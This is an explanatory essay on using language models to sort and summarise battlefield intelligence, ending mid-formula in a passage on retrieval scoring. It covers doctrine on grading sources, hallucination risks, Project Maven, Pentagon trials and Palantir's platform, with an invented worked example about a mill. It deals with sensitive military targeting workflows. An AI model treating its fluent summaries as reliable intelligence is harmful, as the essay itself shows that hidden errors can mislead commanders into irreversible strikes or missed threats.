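# Language models for sorting and summarising battlefield intelligence, and their reliability in war

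## What intelligence staffs do with reports, and what a language model does with text

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. After training on enormous amounts of writing, it can summarise, translate and answer questions. Since 2022 armed forces have used these models for military intelligence, the reports about an enemy that staff officers gather, compare and condense so that a commander can decide what to do. The models sort incoming reports, translate and shorten them, and draft new ones. How far a commander can rely on the result depends on what intelligence staffs do with reports and what a model does with text. The two kinds of work differ considerably, even when the finished pages look alike.

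### The path of a report

Intelligence work starts with a question. In an example from the UK Ministry of Defence's *JDP 2-00 (4th Edition)*, the main British manual on intelligence, published in August 2023, a commander wants to know where the enemy will attack from. The staff narrows this to a question a collector can answer, such as what capability the enemy has to cross the river on the eastern flank. The Ministry divides the job into direction (choosing the questions), collection, processing and dissemination. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022), written for members of the US Congress, lists six categories of work for American forces. In both countries the steps overlap and run at the same time.

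In an invented example, a listening post records a short radio call in which one man tells another that the bread reaches the mill before dawn. The linguist who translates it has to decide whether "bread" means bread, and she adds a note that this unit has used the word for artillery shells before. The Ministry calls this interpretation. Similarly, it says, a human source may describe passing vehicles without being able to identify them, so somebody else has to work out what they were.

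The next step is triage, which means deciding which incoming reports a person should read first, later or not at all. Somebody also logs the intercept with its time, origin and classification, and files it with other items on the same question. The Ministry calls this collation. The log later allows an officer to trace a claim back to its source. The Ministry expected machines to help with this work, and wrote in 2023 that maturing artificial intelligence would learn to point the right user to the most important information at the right time.

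The file on the river crossing now holds four more items. A prisoner told his interrogator two days ago that his battery had almost run out of shells. A patrol saw fresh ruts on the road to the mill. A satellite image from yesterday afternoon shows an empty yard. A resident has posted an undated video of lorries. An analyst has to decide how much to rely on each item, and NATO forces commonly record that judgement as a letter rating the source and a number rating the information.

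The letters rate the source, from A (completely trusted) to E (not trusted at all). The numbers rate the information, from 1 (supported by other sources) to 5 (hardly believable). The staff uses F and 6, which are outside these scales, when it has too little information to judge.

Analysts judge a source's reliability separately from the credibility of its report, because a source's reliability does not determine whether a particular report is true. An improbable report from a usually reliable source gets a grade of B5. A grade of F6 means that analysts do not yet have grounds to judge either the source or the report, not that the report is worthless.

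Then the analyst puts the pieces together and says what they mean for the commander. British analysts must state probability in fixed terms. "Likely" means roughly 55 to 75 per cent, and "highly likely" means roughly 80 to 90. They may separately state their confidence, which depends on how good the information is, how rigorous the analysis was and how quickly the situation could change. For example, the staff might write that the enemy is likely to be stocking shells at the mill, and add that this rests on one intercept and a linguist's reading of a code word. Before the report goes out, someone should check that it answers the question, that its reasoning is sound, and that a reader can tell facts from assumptions and judgements.

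Summarising is part of analysis, because whoever shortens five reports to one paragraph has to decide which of them matter. The Ministry places the general summary of a situation under synthesis, the first part of analysis, and describes synthesis and assessment as principally human work.

The finished product may be an urgent intelligence report, a periodic summary or a spoken briefing. According to the Congressional Research Service, commanders use it to decide which forces to send, when, where and how, and intelligence staffs also analyse and nominate targets. Our invented commander could shell the mill, move a reserve to the river, send a drone for another look, or wait. If time is short, she may get the intercept almost raw. British doctrine allows this if the staff marks the report as unprocessed and possibly unreliable. A summary that omits this marking changes the message, even if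 the rest is accurate.

### The kinds of reporting, and why they disagree

Signals intelligence covers intercepted communications and other electronic emissions such as radar. An intercept can reveal a planner's own words, but often in fragments, in slang or code, and without the half of the conversation that would explain them. Interrogations supply human intelligence, but a prisoner knows only what he saw from where he stood, and he may have reasons to lie. Captured documents and phones don't depend on a prisoner's honesty, but an order found in a dead officer's bag may have lapsed a week earlier.

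Patrols write down what they encountered. The US Army's *FM 2-91.6* (2007) has separate sample formats for a brief spot report, a patrol report and a debriefing by intelligence personnel, so one event may well enter the system more than once. Analysts write imagery reports from pictures taken from the ground, ships, aircraft or satellites. Open-source intelligence comes from public sources (news, social media, commercial data), which are plentiful, but anyone can plant false information in them.

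The Federation of American Scientists (2018), an American research group, quoted a US Army manual as saying that no single collection capability is persistent and accurate enough to supply all the answers. Combining several kinds of collection brings disagreement, which the enemy sometimes causes on purpose. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that deception staffs know how much analysts trust agreement between sources, and therefore plan deceptions that run through several sources at once. Disagreement can also arise when an enemy commander has not made up his mind, or when his units carry out their orders badly, because signs of attack and retreat then appear together. The Ministry tells analysts to evaluate contradictory information and not to discard it merely because it differs.

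Agreement between reports can also mislead. When several agencies pass on the same original report, it can look like several independent ones, a fault known as circular reporting. Reports also go out of date. The satellite image of the empty yard and the intercept about the bread are compatible, since the lorries could have arrived in the night between them, but without their times the two reports would appear to contradict each other.

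A set of intelligence reports is therefore unlike the text people usually ask a machine to shorten, such as a news article, whose author has already reconciled the facts. The file on the mill has five sources of different quality, describing different hours, so a usable summary has to preserve who claimed what, when, and how firmly.

### How a language model produces text

The model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Puscas, in *Large Language Models and International Security*, an introduction for diplomats from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, describes the basic operation. Given the words "United Nations is an", the model computes how probable each possible continuation is, and "international organization" comes out well ahead. In symbols, it estimates

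$$P(x_t \mid x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_{t-1}),$$

the probability of the next token $x_t$ given all the tokens before it. The program picks a token, usually one of the more probable ones, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again. A summary of two hundred words is a few hundred rounds of this. Each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next round, so an early slip can carry the rest of the sentence with it.

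Developers train a language model to predict text by giving it vast quantities of text, most of it from the public internet, and adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions improve. The model learns how words relate, so it represents the "bank" of a river with different numbers from a "bank" that holds savings. A mechanism called attention connects words that are far apart, so the model can link a pronoun on the second page to a name on the first. Some languages have more training text than others, so a model probably handles English better than a regional dialect on a field radio.

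A second round of training makes the model useful. People write example answers for it to imitate, or rank its answers by preference, and a second program learns from those rankings to score further answers. This improves accuracy, but people ranking answers can only penalise the errors they notice, and errors are easy to miss in a confident, tidy answer.

*GenAI in the Military* (Vasankari and Koski, 2025) defines a model's context window as the amount of input it can process in a single exchange. The paper describes one experimental design with a window of more than two million tokens, but a long war produces more text than a headquarters could fit into one request. Other software therefore usually searches the store of reports first and passes selected passages to the model, a step called retrieval. A report that never reaches the window can affect the answer only through what the model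 absorbed in training, which would include nothing from an intercept made last night.

Fluent output is no sign of truth, because the model calculates a probable continuation, and probable sentences can be false. Intelligence writing makes this worse because it is full of stock phrases. "A usually reliable source reported" is a very likely way to begin a sentence in such a document, whether or not anybody graded the source. The model draws on both the reports in its window and patterns from its training, and the finished prose doesn't show which of the two a given phrase came from. A human writer's clumsy or evasive prose sometimes reveals that he does not know something, but a model can write equally smoothly whether or not the information is in the file.

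A hallucination is a statement by a language model that reads like a true one but is false or unsupported by its sources. If a summary puts the number of lorries at three when no report gives a number, that is a hallucination, even if three lorries did arrive. A prisoner's lie is not a hallucination if the summary correctly attributes it to him.

Puscas regards hallucination as an intrinsic limitation that neither larger models nor retrieval can entirely remove, and cites a 2024 theoretical paper by Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli in support. A proof that errors will occur somewhere does not establish how often they occur in a two-page summary of patrol reports. That frequency is most of what matters to a commander, and only tests on such material can measure it.

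### Three kinds of system that news reports run together

"The army used AI to find targets" can refer to at least three different kinds of AI system. A language model takes text and returns text. An image-recognition system takes a picture or video and labels parts of it, for example as probably a tank or probably a lorry. A target-scoring system takes records about people or buildings, such as phone contacts, movements or addresses, and scores each person or building on how closely it resembles those that analysts have previously marked as hostile. The output is typically a ranked list.

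Image systems, scoring systems and language models fail in different ways. An image system can mistake a water tanker for a missile launcher. A scoring system can give a man a high score because he often phones a cousin who is a fighter. A language model can write that two sources confirmed a report when only one did. Test results for one kind of system therefore don't show how reliable the others are.

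People understandably confuse language models with image-recognition systems because some newer models accept pictures as well as text, and military software often puts several tools in one interface. The Maven Smart System, which the company Palantir built for the US military, combines intelligence data for analysis and targeting and also gives access to language models. An officer using such a system might read a machine-written paragraph about an object that an image system labelled. If the label was wrong, the paragraph will repeat the mistake even if the language model reports the label accurately.

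Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems differ in who decides. Once a person has activated an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. A decision-support system informs or recommends, and a person formally decides. Language models that summarise intelligence are decision-support systems, so objections to weapons that fire by themselves do not automatically apply to them. But an officer who has read only the summary has little to check it against, and people tend to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny (automation bias). She may therefore make the formal decision on the basis of the model's error.

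### Why a wrong summary matters more here than in an office

If a language model makes a mistake in the minutes of an office meeting, somebody who attended will probably notice and can correct it by email. In *On Large Language Models in National Security Applications* (2024), Caballero and Jenkins argue that the stakes are higher in war, even when a model only summarises, because a hallucination may be catastrophic if the summary informs senior decisions.

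Time is part of the reason. The commander with the report about the mill has until dawn, and the shells may move while her staff rereads the originals. Secrecy matters at least as much. Staffs deliberately blend material from several sources to conceal where each piece came from, partly so that more people can read the result. The UK Ministry of Defence recommends this practice, and it is a sensible way to protect an agent or a broken cipher. But it means that the final reader may not be allowed to see the intercept itself. She also cannot ask the enemy radio operator what he meant by "bread".

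Human staffs also make these mistakes, and the Ministry lists the limits of human judgement first among the limitations of intelligence. But a linguist who misheard the call can say how sure she was, and the log will show that she translated it.

Nobody can undo an artillery strike on a mill that turns out to have held flour and the people who worked there. Failing to act can be just as irreversible. If the summary leaves out the linguist's note about the code word, the commander reads about a bread delivery and turns to something more urgent, and the enemy's guns receive their shells by morning.

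## 2022 to 2023: more reports than people could read, and the first trials

Armed forces were collecting more intelligence than they could read long before anyone offered them a language model. The best public figures are for American drone video. *Big Data at War*, an essay from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, reports that American drones sent back more than 327,000 hours of video in 2011, or 37 years of footage. By one estimate, US Central Command, the headquarters for operations in the Middle East, collected roughly 700,000 hours in 2017. Watching all of that once would take 350 people, each working 2,000 hours a year, and they would also have to work out what they were seeing, write it up and get it to troops in the field while it still mattered. In 2016 Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's under secretary for acquisition, watched video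 from tactical drones in Baghdad, asked who was analysing it and was told that nobody was.

In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day's images from the company's satellites. CSIS reported this in its June 2026 explainer, *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* If so, keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts. Maxar sells the images, so its officers have no reason to understate how many there are. Nobody needs to study every square kilometre of empty desert, but a staff doesn't know which areas are empty until a person or a program has looked.

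The amount of text grew as well. Task Force 714, the American special operations unit that hunted al-Qaeda's network in Iraq, carried out 18 raids in August 2004 and 300 in August 2006, and brought back documents, hard drives, thumb drives and phones. The unit added many more analysts, an approach the Modern War Institute calls unsustainable in the long run, and built large databases for them to search.

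Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 added intercepted radio calls, drone footage and a stream of public posts from soldiers and residents. Counts of this material are much harder to find than the American video figures. Ukraine's own language-model tools mostly came in the following years.

The Pentagon had founded Project Maven in 2017 to analyse drone video with software. Its first image-recognition programs got only about half of their detections right. Its programs were already analysing some text as Maven spread in 2018, according to a Lawfare review of Katrina Manson's book about the project. By 2022 Maven had expanded to captured enemy material, maritime intelligence and publicly available information.

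In April 2022 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, announced that it would take over Maven's imagery work. Its officials said there was more data than human analysts could process, as C4ISRNET reported in *Intelligence agency takes over Project Maven, the Pentagon's signature AI scheme* (2022). The text-based functions of the Maven Smart System went to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which tried out language models the following summer.

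### Why searching was not enough

A staff that cannot read every report can search them, but a search can miss relevant ones. SAS's *NLP for military intelligence* (2019) gives the example of an analyst looking for reports in which a phrase for an improvised explosive device appears within ten words of a term such as "vehicle", "patrol" or "unit". The search returns only exact matches, so it misses reports that instead use VBIED, the usual abbreviation for a car bomb, or RCIED, for a bomb set off by radio. SAS sells text-analysis software, so it had an incentive to choose a clumsy query. A good analyst would add the abbreviations, but she can add only the words she thinks of, in the languages and spellings she knows.

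A search for "shells" or "artillery" would miss the intercept about the bread and the mill, and a search for "bread" would bring up every report of a ration delivery in the sector. Specialists describe this trade-off in terms of recall, the share of important reports that a system flags, and precision, the share of flagged reports that are important. Widening a query usually raises recall and lowers precision, until the analyst again has more reports than she can read.

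Intelligence agencies also had programs that did more than match words. The CIA was already using software to translate and to alert analysts outside working hours, as Bajak reported in *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (2024), an Associated Press article. Analysts could learn from an alert that they needed to come in and look at something, but not what had happened, because that was classified. In Afghanistan, analysts had *Raven Sentry*, a program that predicted where attacks would take place. People still had to read the reports and write the summary for the commander.

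A language model seemed to remove that last step. It can connect "VBIED" with "car bomb" because both appeared in similar sentences in its training text, it accepts questions in ordinary words, and it writes the paragraph. It still could not identify "bread" as one enemy unit's word for shells unless the text it received included the linguist's note.

### The adopters' case

The people who wanted these tools were comparing a language model with having nobody read the reports, rather than with a careful analyst who had all afternoon. If the intercept about the mill lies unread until noon, the enemy's guns have their shells by morning, just as they would if a machine had left out the linguist's note. Kendall's visit to Baghdad showed that such situations were real. An unread report can lead to deaths just as a misread one can, but the failure is harder to trace because there is no written mistake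 to blame on anyone.

Task Force 714 is the adopters' best historical example. Its analysts and raiders went through captured documents and phones together straight after a night raid, and sometimes found a target that the unit struck immediately. Faster reading helped make 300 raids a month possible, although the Modern War Institute gives as much credit to reorganisation and to agencies sharing secrets with each other.

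Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, recalled in 2026 that analysts used to spend about 3 per cent of their time analysing and 97 per cent getting the data together. This sounds more like a figure of speech than a measurement. But even if analysts spent only half that much time gathering data, software that did this for them would free more working hours than any realistic recruitment drive would add.

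Finally, an opponent may decide faster. In 2023 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office relaunched a series of exercises called the Global Information Dominance Experiments. The announcement, DVIDS's *DoD Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office Hosts Global Information Dominance Experiments*, gave one aim as "faster decision-making than our adversaries". *How Large-Language Models Can Revolutionize Military Planning* (2023), an enthusiastic article published that April, opens with an invented quarrel between a colonel who wants to re-enact the Battle of Cannae and a major who tests the plan by querying a language model fed with intelligence reports. They are named Colonel Luddite and Major Turing, and the reader is clearly meant to side with the major.

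This case is very strong for reports that nobody would otherwise have opened. If a model wrongly flags one of those, an analyst loses a few minutes, and if it misses one, she is no worse off than she would be without the model. The case is much weaker when an officer reads a summary in place of reports she would have read herself, because a summary with mistakes then replaces her own, better reading. The same software does both jobs, and an officer who is short of time can start using it in the second way without deciding to.

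### Twenty people instead of two thousand

Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, contains a comparison that CSIS describes as the most striking public measure of what the Maven Smart System adds to productivity. Between June 2023 and February 2024, Probasco and her team interviewed current and former members of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Pentagon officials and contractors, and watched one development exercise. The corps had been improving the system through the Scarlet Dragon exercises, in which soldiers and programmers practised finding possible targets, working out which ones they could lawfully strike, ranking them and assigning them to firing units. The exercises progressed from simulations to live rounds.

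Probasco reports that the corps matched the performance of the American targeting cell from the invasion of Iraq, which many regard as the most efficient in US military history. The corps did this with about 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in the Iraq cell. Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. At that rate, each of the 20 people would have 72 seconds per decision.

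The result would be remarkable if it holds, but the study gives readers little to check it with. Probasco set out to explain how the corps and its contractors built the system, and she left out details of how it works because it was still in use. "Performance" might mean targets per hour or correct targets per hour, and she doesn't report how many mistakes either cell made. One cell was fighting a war, and the other was on exercise two decades later with better satellites and networks. *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*, a second-hand account of separate tests, reports that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts working with the same corps. So the small cell could well have been as fast as the large one but less accurate.

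The study also does not measure language models. The version of Maven that Probasco describes combined image recognition with software that passed requests from the analyst to the commander and then to the guns. Palantir announced the partnership that brought Claude, a language model from the American company Anthropic, to classified networks only in November 2024, three months after her study came out. Her comparison supports the claim that a few people can move targets through a chain of approval quickly once the data are in one place. She did not study whether a machine can do the reading of 2,000 people.

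According to her interviews, soldiers noticed that an algorithm was doing worse as the weather changed, and they worked with the developers to improve it. In other cases, operators switched algorithms off when they saw the accuracy drop. They could do this because errors in image recognition are often easy to see, such as a box drawn around a bush. Errors in a written summary are harder to notice because a false sentence looks like the true ones around it.

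### The first trials

In an early use of such tools by American intelligence, the Defense Intelligence Agency coordinated a 2019 operation called Sable Spear against the Chinese trade in fentanyl, a synthetic opioid. Rhombus Power, a Silicon Valley firm, collected and analysed unclassified data, mostly from the internet and the dark web. Bajak reported that the operation found twice as many companies and 400 per cent more people in illegal or suspicious trade than human analysts had found alone. The firm also used generative AI, meaning systems that produce text or images, to summarise the evidence for possible criminal cases, three years before ChatGPT made language models famous.

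The numbers from Sable Spear measure the search for suspects, but not the accuracy of the summaries, which more closely resemble later military use. A list five times as long is better only if the extra people belong on it, and there is no public record of how many did. Rhombus later used generative AI to predict Russia's invasion of Ukraine four months ahead, with 80 per cent certainty. That is impressive as a single forecast, but one correct prediction cannot show that 80 per cent was the right level of certainty.

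The Pentagon's first well-documented trial of language models came in the sixth of its Global Information Dominance Experiments, which ran from 5 June to 26 July 2023. According to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (2023), military and civilian staff from every service branch and several combatant commands took part, some at the Pentagon and others from field offices around the world. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon testing generative AI in ‘global information dominance’ experiments* reported that Margie Palmieri, the office's deputy chief, said they were experimenting with about five models to learn how they worked, whether the Pentagon could adapt them to its own data, and how people used them. One of the five was apparently Donovan, according to its maker, Scale AI.

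The most quoted result is that one model answered a request for information in ten minutes, a task that could normally take days and involve several people. OODA Loop, a news site summarising a Bloomberg report, describes this result and says that staff gave the models classified operational information. Matthew Strohmeyer, the Air Force colonel in charge, called an early test "highly successful" and very fast, but added that the technology was not "ready for primetime right now".

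The ten-minute figure measures only speed. To judge the quality of the answer, the organisers would have needed a staff to answer the same requests in the old way, and reviewers to check both sets of answers against the original reports without knowing which was which. Palmieri did not say how well the models were performing. She said that part of the purpose was to work out what to measure, because there weren't "really great evaluation metrics for generative AI yet". Officers were therefore putting classified material into these models before their own office had worked out how to evaluate the output.

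On 10 August 2023 the deputy secretary of defense, Kathleen Hicks, set up Task Force Lima to deal with such questions. In her memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of CDAO Generative AI and Large Language Models Task Force* (2023), she directed the group to develop, evaluate, recommend and monitor the technology across the department. She wanted promising projects to go faster and the risks to be guarded against, but she did not say which should take priority if the two conflicted, or set an error rate that would rule out a particular use.

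In a later round of the exercises, supply officers used software like ChatGPT to help write logistics plans. Strohmeyer was measured in his praise, telling an audience that it was proving valuable "for certain use cases", Breaking Defense reported. Developers have since replaced the models of 2023 several times, so his assessment is weak evidence about the models in service today. The published accounts of those first trials do not record how often a model invented or dropped a fact, whether the officers noticed, or how it handled sources that were contradictory or deliberately false. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI*, published in March 2026, still found that many claims about the effectiveness of military AI were untested.

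### What officials warned

Palmieri called hallucination "a huge problem" for the Pentagon and complained that it was getting too little attention. Her colleague Maynard Holliday, the deputy chief technology officer for critical technologies, said the department would not field commercial products such as ChatGPT as they stood, but would have models trained on its own data and running on its own protected computers. That would help with secrecy and military vocabulary, but would not by itself stop a model from writing a plausible sentence that no report supports.

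The best-known warning came from Nand Mulchandani, the CIA's first chief technology officer. Because these models hallucinate, he thought analysts should treat one as a "crazy, drunk friend", who may have real insight and creativity but also makes things up. He saw its main use as a virtual assistant that picks out the item that matters from a pile of similar ones. His advice is sensible, but following it means checking the model's output, and an analyst who checks every line of a summary against the original reports loses much of the time the summary saved. Mulchandani also said that analysts must be able to mark "with absolute certainty" where information comes from, which they can't do from a summary unless its sources are attached.

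Zachery Tyson Brown, a former defence intelligence officer, went further. He compared analysis to a jigsaw puzzle in which somebody keeps stealing your pieces and slipping in pieces from a different puzzle. In his view, models predict but do not reason, so they are poorly suited to a contest with professional deceivers. His description of the work is hard to fault, but only tests could settle whether a system that predicts text can handle deception well enough to be useful, and in 2023 neither he nor the enthusiasts had any. A year later, *On Large Language Models in National Security Applications* took a middle position, recommending the models for supporting roles but not for leading strategic decisions. Sorting and summarising are supporting roles, so this advice would still have allowed the models to be used on intelligence reports.

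Linda Weissgold, the CIA's deputy director of analysis until 2023, did not think a president would ever accept an intelligence officer who could only say that "the black box just told me so". John Beieler, the head of AI at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, pointed out that nobody could reliably make a model forget a single piece of information it had been trained on. He did not want the agencies to move quickly and discover two or three years later that a model did something they had not anticipated.

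By May 2024, when Bajak's article appeared, thousands of analysts across the 18 American intelligence agencies were using Osiris, a tool the CIA had built from several commercial models. It wrote annotated summaries and answered follow-up questions, using only public and commercially available data. Mulchandani would not say whether the CIA was using generative AI for anything major on its classified networks.

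## 2023 to 2024: how models were connected to classified reporting

Setting up a language model to read classified reports is mostly conventional software engineering. The agency has to run the model on a protected network, because analysts cannot put secret intercepts into a chatbot on a company's ordinary servers. It also has to connect the model to the databases that hold the reports and make sure that users see only what they are cleared to see.

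Palantir sells such a system, the Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP), and publishes detailed manuals for it, which it keeps revising. The manuals cover a product that companies also buy, and one worked example concerns insurance claims for collisions with animals. How a particular headquarters has set up its classified copy is mostly secret. CSIS notes that few people outside the government and its contractors know how the Maven Smart System works.

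### A demonstration and a pilot

Palantir introduced AIP in April 2023 with a video of a fictional crisis. In it, an operator watching eastern Europe gets an alert that military equipment is massing in a field 30 kilometres from friendly forces. AI News reported that the operator can then type questions into a chat window, such as which enemy units are in the region and how many Javelin anti-tank missiles a friendly team has. According to *Battlefield Chat*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the system displays satellite images, and a separate image-recognition model finds a tank in them. The operator sends a drone for a closer look and asks for three courses of action. The chatbot proposes a fighter jet, long-range artillery, or infantry with shoulder-launched missiles. A commander chooses the infantry, and the system plans their route.

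NDTV's *US Military Could Use AI Chatbots For War Planning, Palantir Demo Suggests*, drawing on a Wired report, describes a demonstration in which an analyst asks a chatbot what unit may be present. The chatbot suggests an armoured battalion, based on the pattern of equipment.

Ordinary software can look up the number of Javelins, but the identity of the enemy unit has to be inferred, and a few armoured vehicles in a field could also be a repair yard or a set of decoys. A chat window may present each answer as a short, confident sentence. The courses of action then depend on the inference, because a response suited to a battalion would probably not suit a repair yard.

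Palantir promised that users could control what each model was able to do, and that the platform would keep a secure record of everything operators and software did. Such a record helps investigators afterwards, but not a commander who has to decide immediately. Palantir's video of the platform showed an invented crisis, so it is not evidence that the models were accurate. Engadget's *Palantir shows off an AI that can go to war* observed that the operator in the video did little more than nod along, and that Palantir did not explain in it how it would stop the models from hallucinating. The models shown were also small, with 3 billion to 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

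*How Large-Language Models Can Revolutionize Military Planning*, the article with Colonel Luddite and Major Turing, describes a pilot at the Marine Corps' School of Advanced Warfighting, where students used a model in a planning exercise. Volunteers from Scale AI built the experimental system, called Hermes, loaded it with military doctrine, open-source intelligence and academic work on deterrence, and trained the students to question it. The students were planning how to deter an adversary without fighting, so many of their questions were about trade, elections and infrastructure. Others were about doctrine, including "What is a joint blockade?" and a question about how a certain country uses its diesel submarines.

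The two authors, a professor at the school and a manager at Scale AI, found Hermes outstanding on doctrine and useful for refining plans, but wrote that language models tend to struggle with distances and counting. They concluded that officers must help programmers understand military work and that people must still check for hallucinations. They also warned that an untrained user who relies only on the output risks confirming what they already believe.

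The pilot is encouraging for one fairly easy task, answering questions about doctrine. The answers are usually in documents that somebody wrote carefully and checked, whereas the reports about the mill are fragments that partly disagree. The acknowledged weaknesses, counting and distances, matter a great deal when an analyst needs to know how many lorries there are and how far they are from the river. The team logged the students' questions and watched for hallucinations, but the article gives no count of hallucinations and does not compare the students with a group that worked without Hermes. The team called the pilot "only illustrative" and wanted a twin of Hermes on a classified network, with access to the full inventory of classified plans.

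### Getting the reports into the system

The first step in building such a system is ingestion, which means copying reports from different units' databases into a common store. Breaking Defense (2025), writing about NATO's purchase of the Maven Smart System, describes the alternative as hours or days of searching several databases that often don't work together. Ordinary software does nearly all of this work. Palantir's software converts the records into objects, such as a vehicle, a unit or a report, and stores each object's properties and links to other objects. The company calls the resulting catalogue the Ontology.

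Mistakes can enter before any language model is involved. Suppose one database uses local time, another uses Greenwich time, and the conversion fails. The radio call about the bread then has a recorded time that is several hours off, perhaps after dawn, and every later summary repeats the error.

Access rights are also part of this step. Palantir's *AIP architecture* describes software that limits what people and AI programs can do according to the user's role, the markings on the data and the purpose of the work, and that logs what they do. So two officers can ask the same question and get different answers. An officer who is not cleared for intercepts would get a paragraph about the mill based on the ruts, the empty yard and the resident's video. The paragraph might seem complete even though it leaves out the intercept, which is the most important report.

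These controls are a good reason to give a model reports when a question comes up rather than train it on them. Fortune (2026) warns that training on confidential data could expose the wrong information to the wrong people. Software can check a document's marking before showing it to a user, but training spreads the document's contents across billions of numbers that carry no markings. Palantir says the outside companies whose models it offers do not keep the data it sends them or use it for training.

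Next, a speech-recognition model transcribes the recording, and a language model can translate the text. Ordinary software stores the audio file with its time and frequency. In its list of supported models, Palantir recommends its own hosted copy of Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, for places that cannot connect to OpenAI or Microsoft's cloud. That copy handles finished recordings but not live audio. For telling several speakers apart, Palantir recommends a different model, which runs only through OpenAI or Microsoft. On a network cut off from both, a person may still have to work out who said what. The list includes no error rates for any of these models.

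When a word is unclear, a human linguist would mark it as unclear, but a model may fill the gap with a likely word, which makes the whole transcript look equally certain. Even a correct translation of a word such as "bread" needs the linguist's note beside it.

The model can then extract names, places, times and equipment into separate fields, so that ordinary software can sort reports and draw them on a map. To turn "before dawn" into a date and an hour, it needs to know when the call took place. It also has to turn "the mill" into a single place, though a conventional gazetteer might list four mills in the district. If it chooses the wrong one, the map will show a precise but wrong location. Uncertainty is also hard to record. If the equipment field accepts only a fixed list of items, "bread, possibly shells" has to become either artillery ammunition or nothing.

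Then the system looks for duplicates. Ordinary software can catch identical copies, but matching two accounts of the same event in different words requires a model that turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. The model places texts with similar meanings close together, and software measures the distance between them and proposes a match when it is small.

Duplicate detection can merge separate events or count one event twice. Two convoys on successive nights can produce very similar reports, and if the system merges them, the file leaves out half of the enemy's shells. If it fails to link a patrol's spot report with the same patrol's debriefing, one sighting looks like two, which is circular reporting. Linking suspected duplicates is safer than deleting one, because the deleted report may contain the only mention of a number plate.

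### Which reports to read first

A model can score each report for urgency. People choose the score above which a report is flagged for an analyst, and ordinary software applies this threshold and sorts the queue. Recall (the share of important reports that are flagged) and precision (the share of flagged reports that are important) measure how well the flagging works.

In a hypothetical example, a headquarters receives 10,000 reports a day, of which 20 are important. A system with 95 per cent recall flags 19 of the 20. It also wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other 9,980, or about 200 reports. Analysts therefore receive about 219 reports. Only 19 of these are important, so precision is about 9 per cent.

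Because unimportant reports are so much more common, a system that is wrong about only 2 per cent of them produces ten false alarms for every report worth reading. The system sorts about 9,800 of the 10,000 reports correctly, so a seller could truthfully advertise it as 98 per cent accurate, even though a program that never flagged anything would be 99.8 per cent accurate.

Precision of 9 per cent may still be useful. At two minutes a report, one analyst can read the 219 in a little over seven hours. If she spent the same time on reports picked at random, she would on average find fewer than one of the 20. An analyst using keyword searches and her own experience is a more realistic comparison. She would do better than chance, but seems unlikely to find 19.

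The staff can move the threshold. In the table the middle row is the example above, and the other two are equally invented.

| Threshold | Important reports found | Missed | False alarms | Precision | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 16 | 4 | 50 | 24% | about 2 hours |
| Middle | 19 | 1 | 200 | 9% | about 7 hours |
| Loose | 20 | 0 | 1,000 | 2% | about 34 hours |

Moving from the strict setting to the middle one finds three more important reports and adds 150 false alarms, or 50 for each report. Moving from middle to loose finds one more and adds 800. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the report contains and how many people the headquarters has. Each false alarm takes two minutes to read, and reading 800 of them is well worth it to find the intercept about the mill if there are enough analysts. If there is only one, the loose setting gives her 34 hours of reading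 a day. She will skim or stop partway down the queue, and the reports she doesn't reach will be missed just as if the system had never flagged them.

Staff notice false alarms more readily than missed reports. Analysts open every false alarm, so the staff know how many there are and complain about them. The missed report stays unopened among some 9,780 others that the system correctly put aside. If the staff read 500 of the set-aside reports at random every day, the work would take nearly 17 hours a day, and the sample would contain the missed report about once in 20 days. A headquarters that adjusts its threshold in response to complaints will therefore tend to make it stricter, and the queue will seem to improve each time.

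A model is also likely to miss some kinds of report more often than others. It probably gives a high score to a report that openly mentions artillery and a low score to a report of two men discussing a bread delivery. If the enemy uses code for what matters most to him, the reports he most wants to hide are the most likely to score low. An average recall of 95 per cent, measured mostly on plainly worded reports, would not reveal this.

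### Finding passages and writing the answer

Triage sends reports to a reader before she asks a question, while retrieval takes her question and searches the store for passages that may answer it. Palantir's guide *Ontology-augmented generation* advises customers to skip the search if all their material fits into the model's context window, and gives the example of a model that can take in more than 300 pages. The file on the mill would easily fit in that window, but a day's 10,000 reports would still need a search.

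For larger collections, the software cuts documents into passages, called chunks, and an embedding model turns each chunk and the question into numbers. Ordinary software then picks the chunks whose numbers are closest to the question's. The number of chunks it picks is a setting, and one of Palantir's examples uses five. If the linguist's note comes at the end of a long report, it may end up in a different chunk from the intercept, so that the model receives the reference to bread without the note explaining it.

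Palantir describes several ways to improve the search. In one, a language model can first add related words to a keyword query. For a question about shells, it would presumably add "ammunition" and "rounds".

In another method, a language model first writes a made-up passage that would answer the question, and the software then looks for real passages that resemble it. This helps because an answer usually looks more like another answer than like a question. In intelligence work, however, the made-up passage describes the model's version of a typical delivery of shells, so the search favours reports that match it. Palantir's insurance example doesn't show this drawback.

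Customers can also combine a keyword search with a search by meaning. Palantir gives a formula that adds up a score for each document $d$ over the lists of results:

$$\text{score}(d) = \sum_i \frac{1}{k + r_i(d)}.$$

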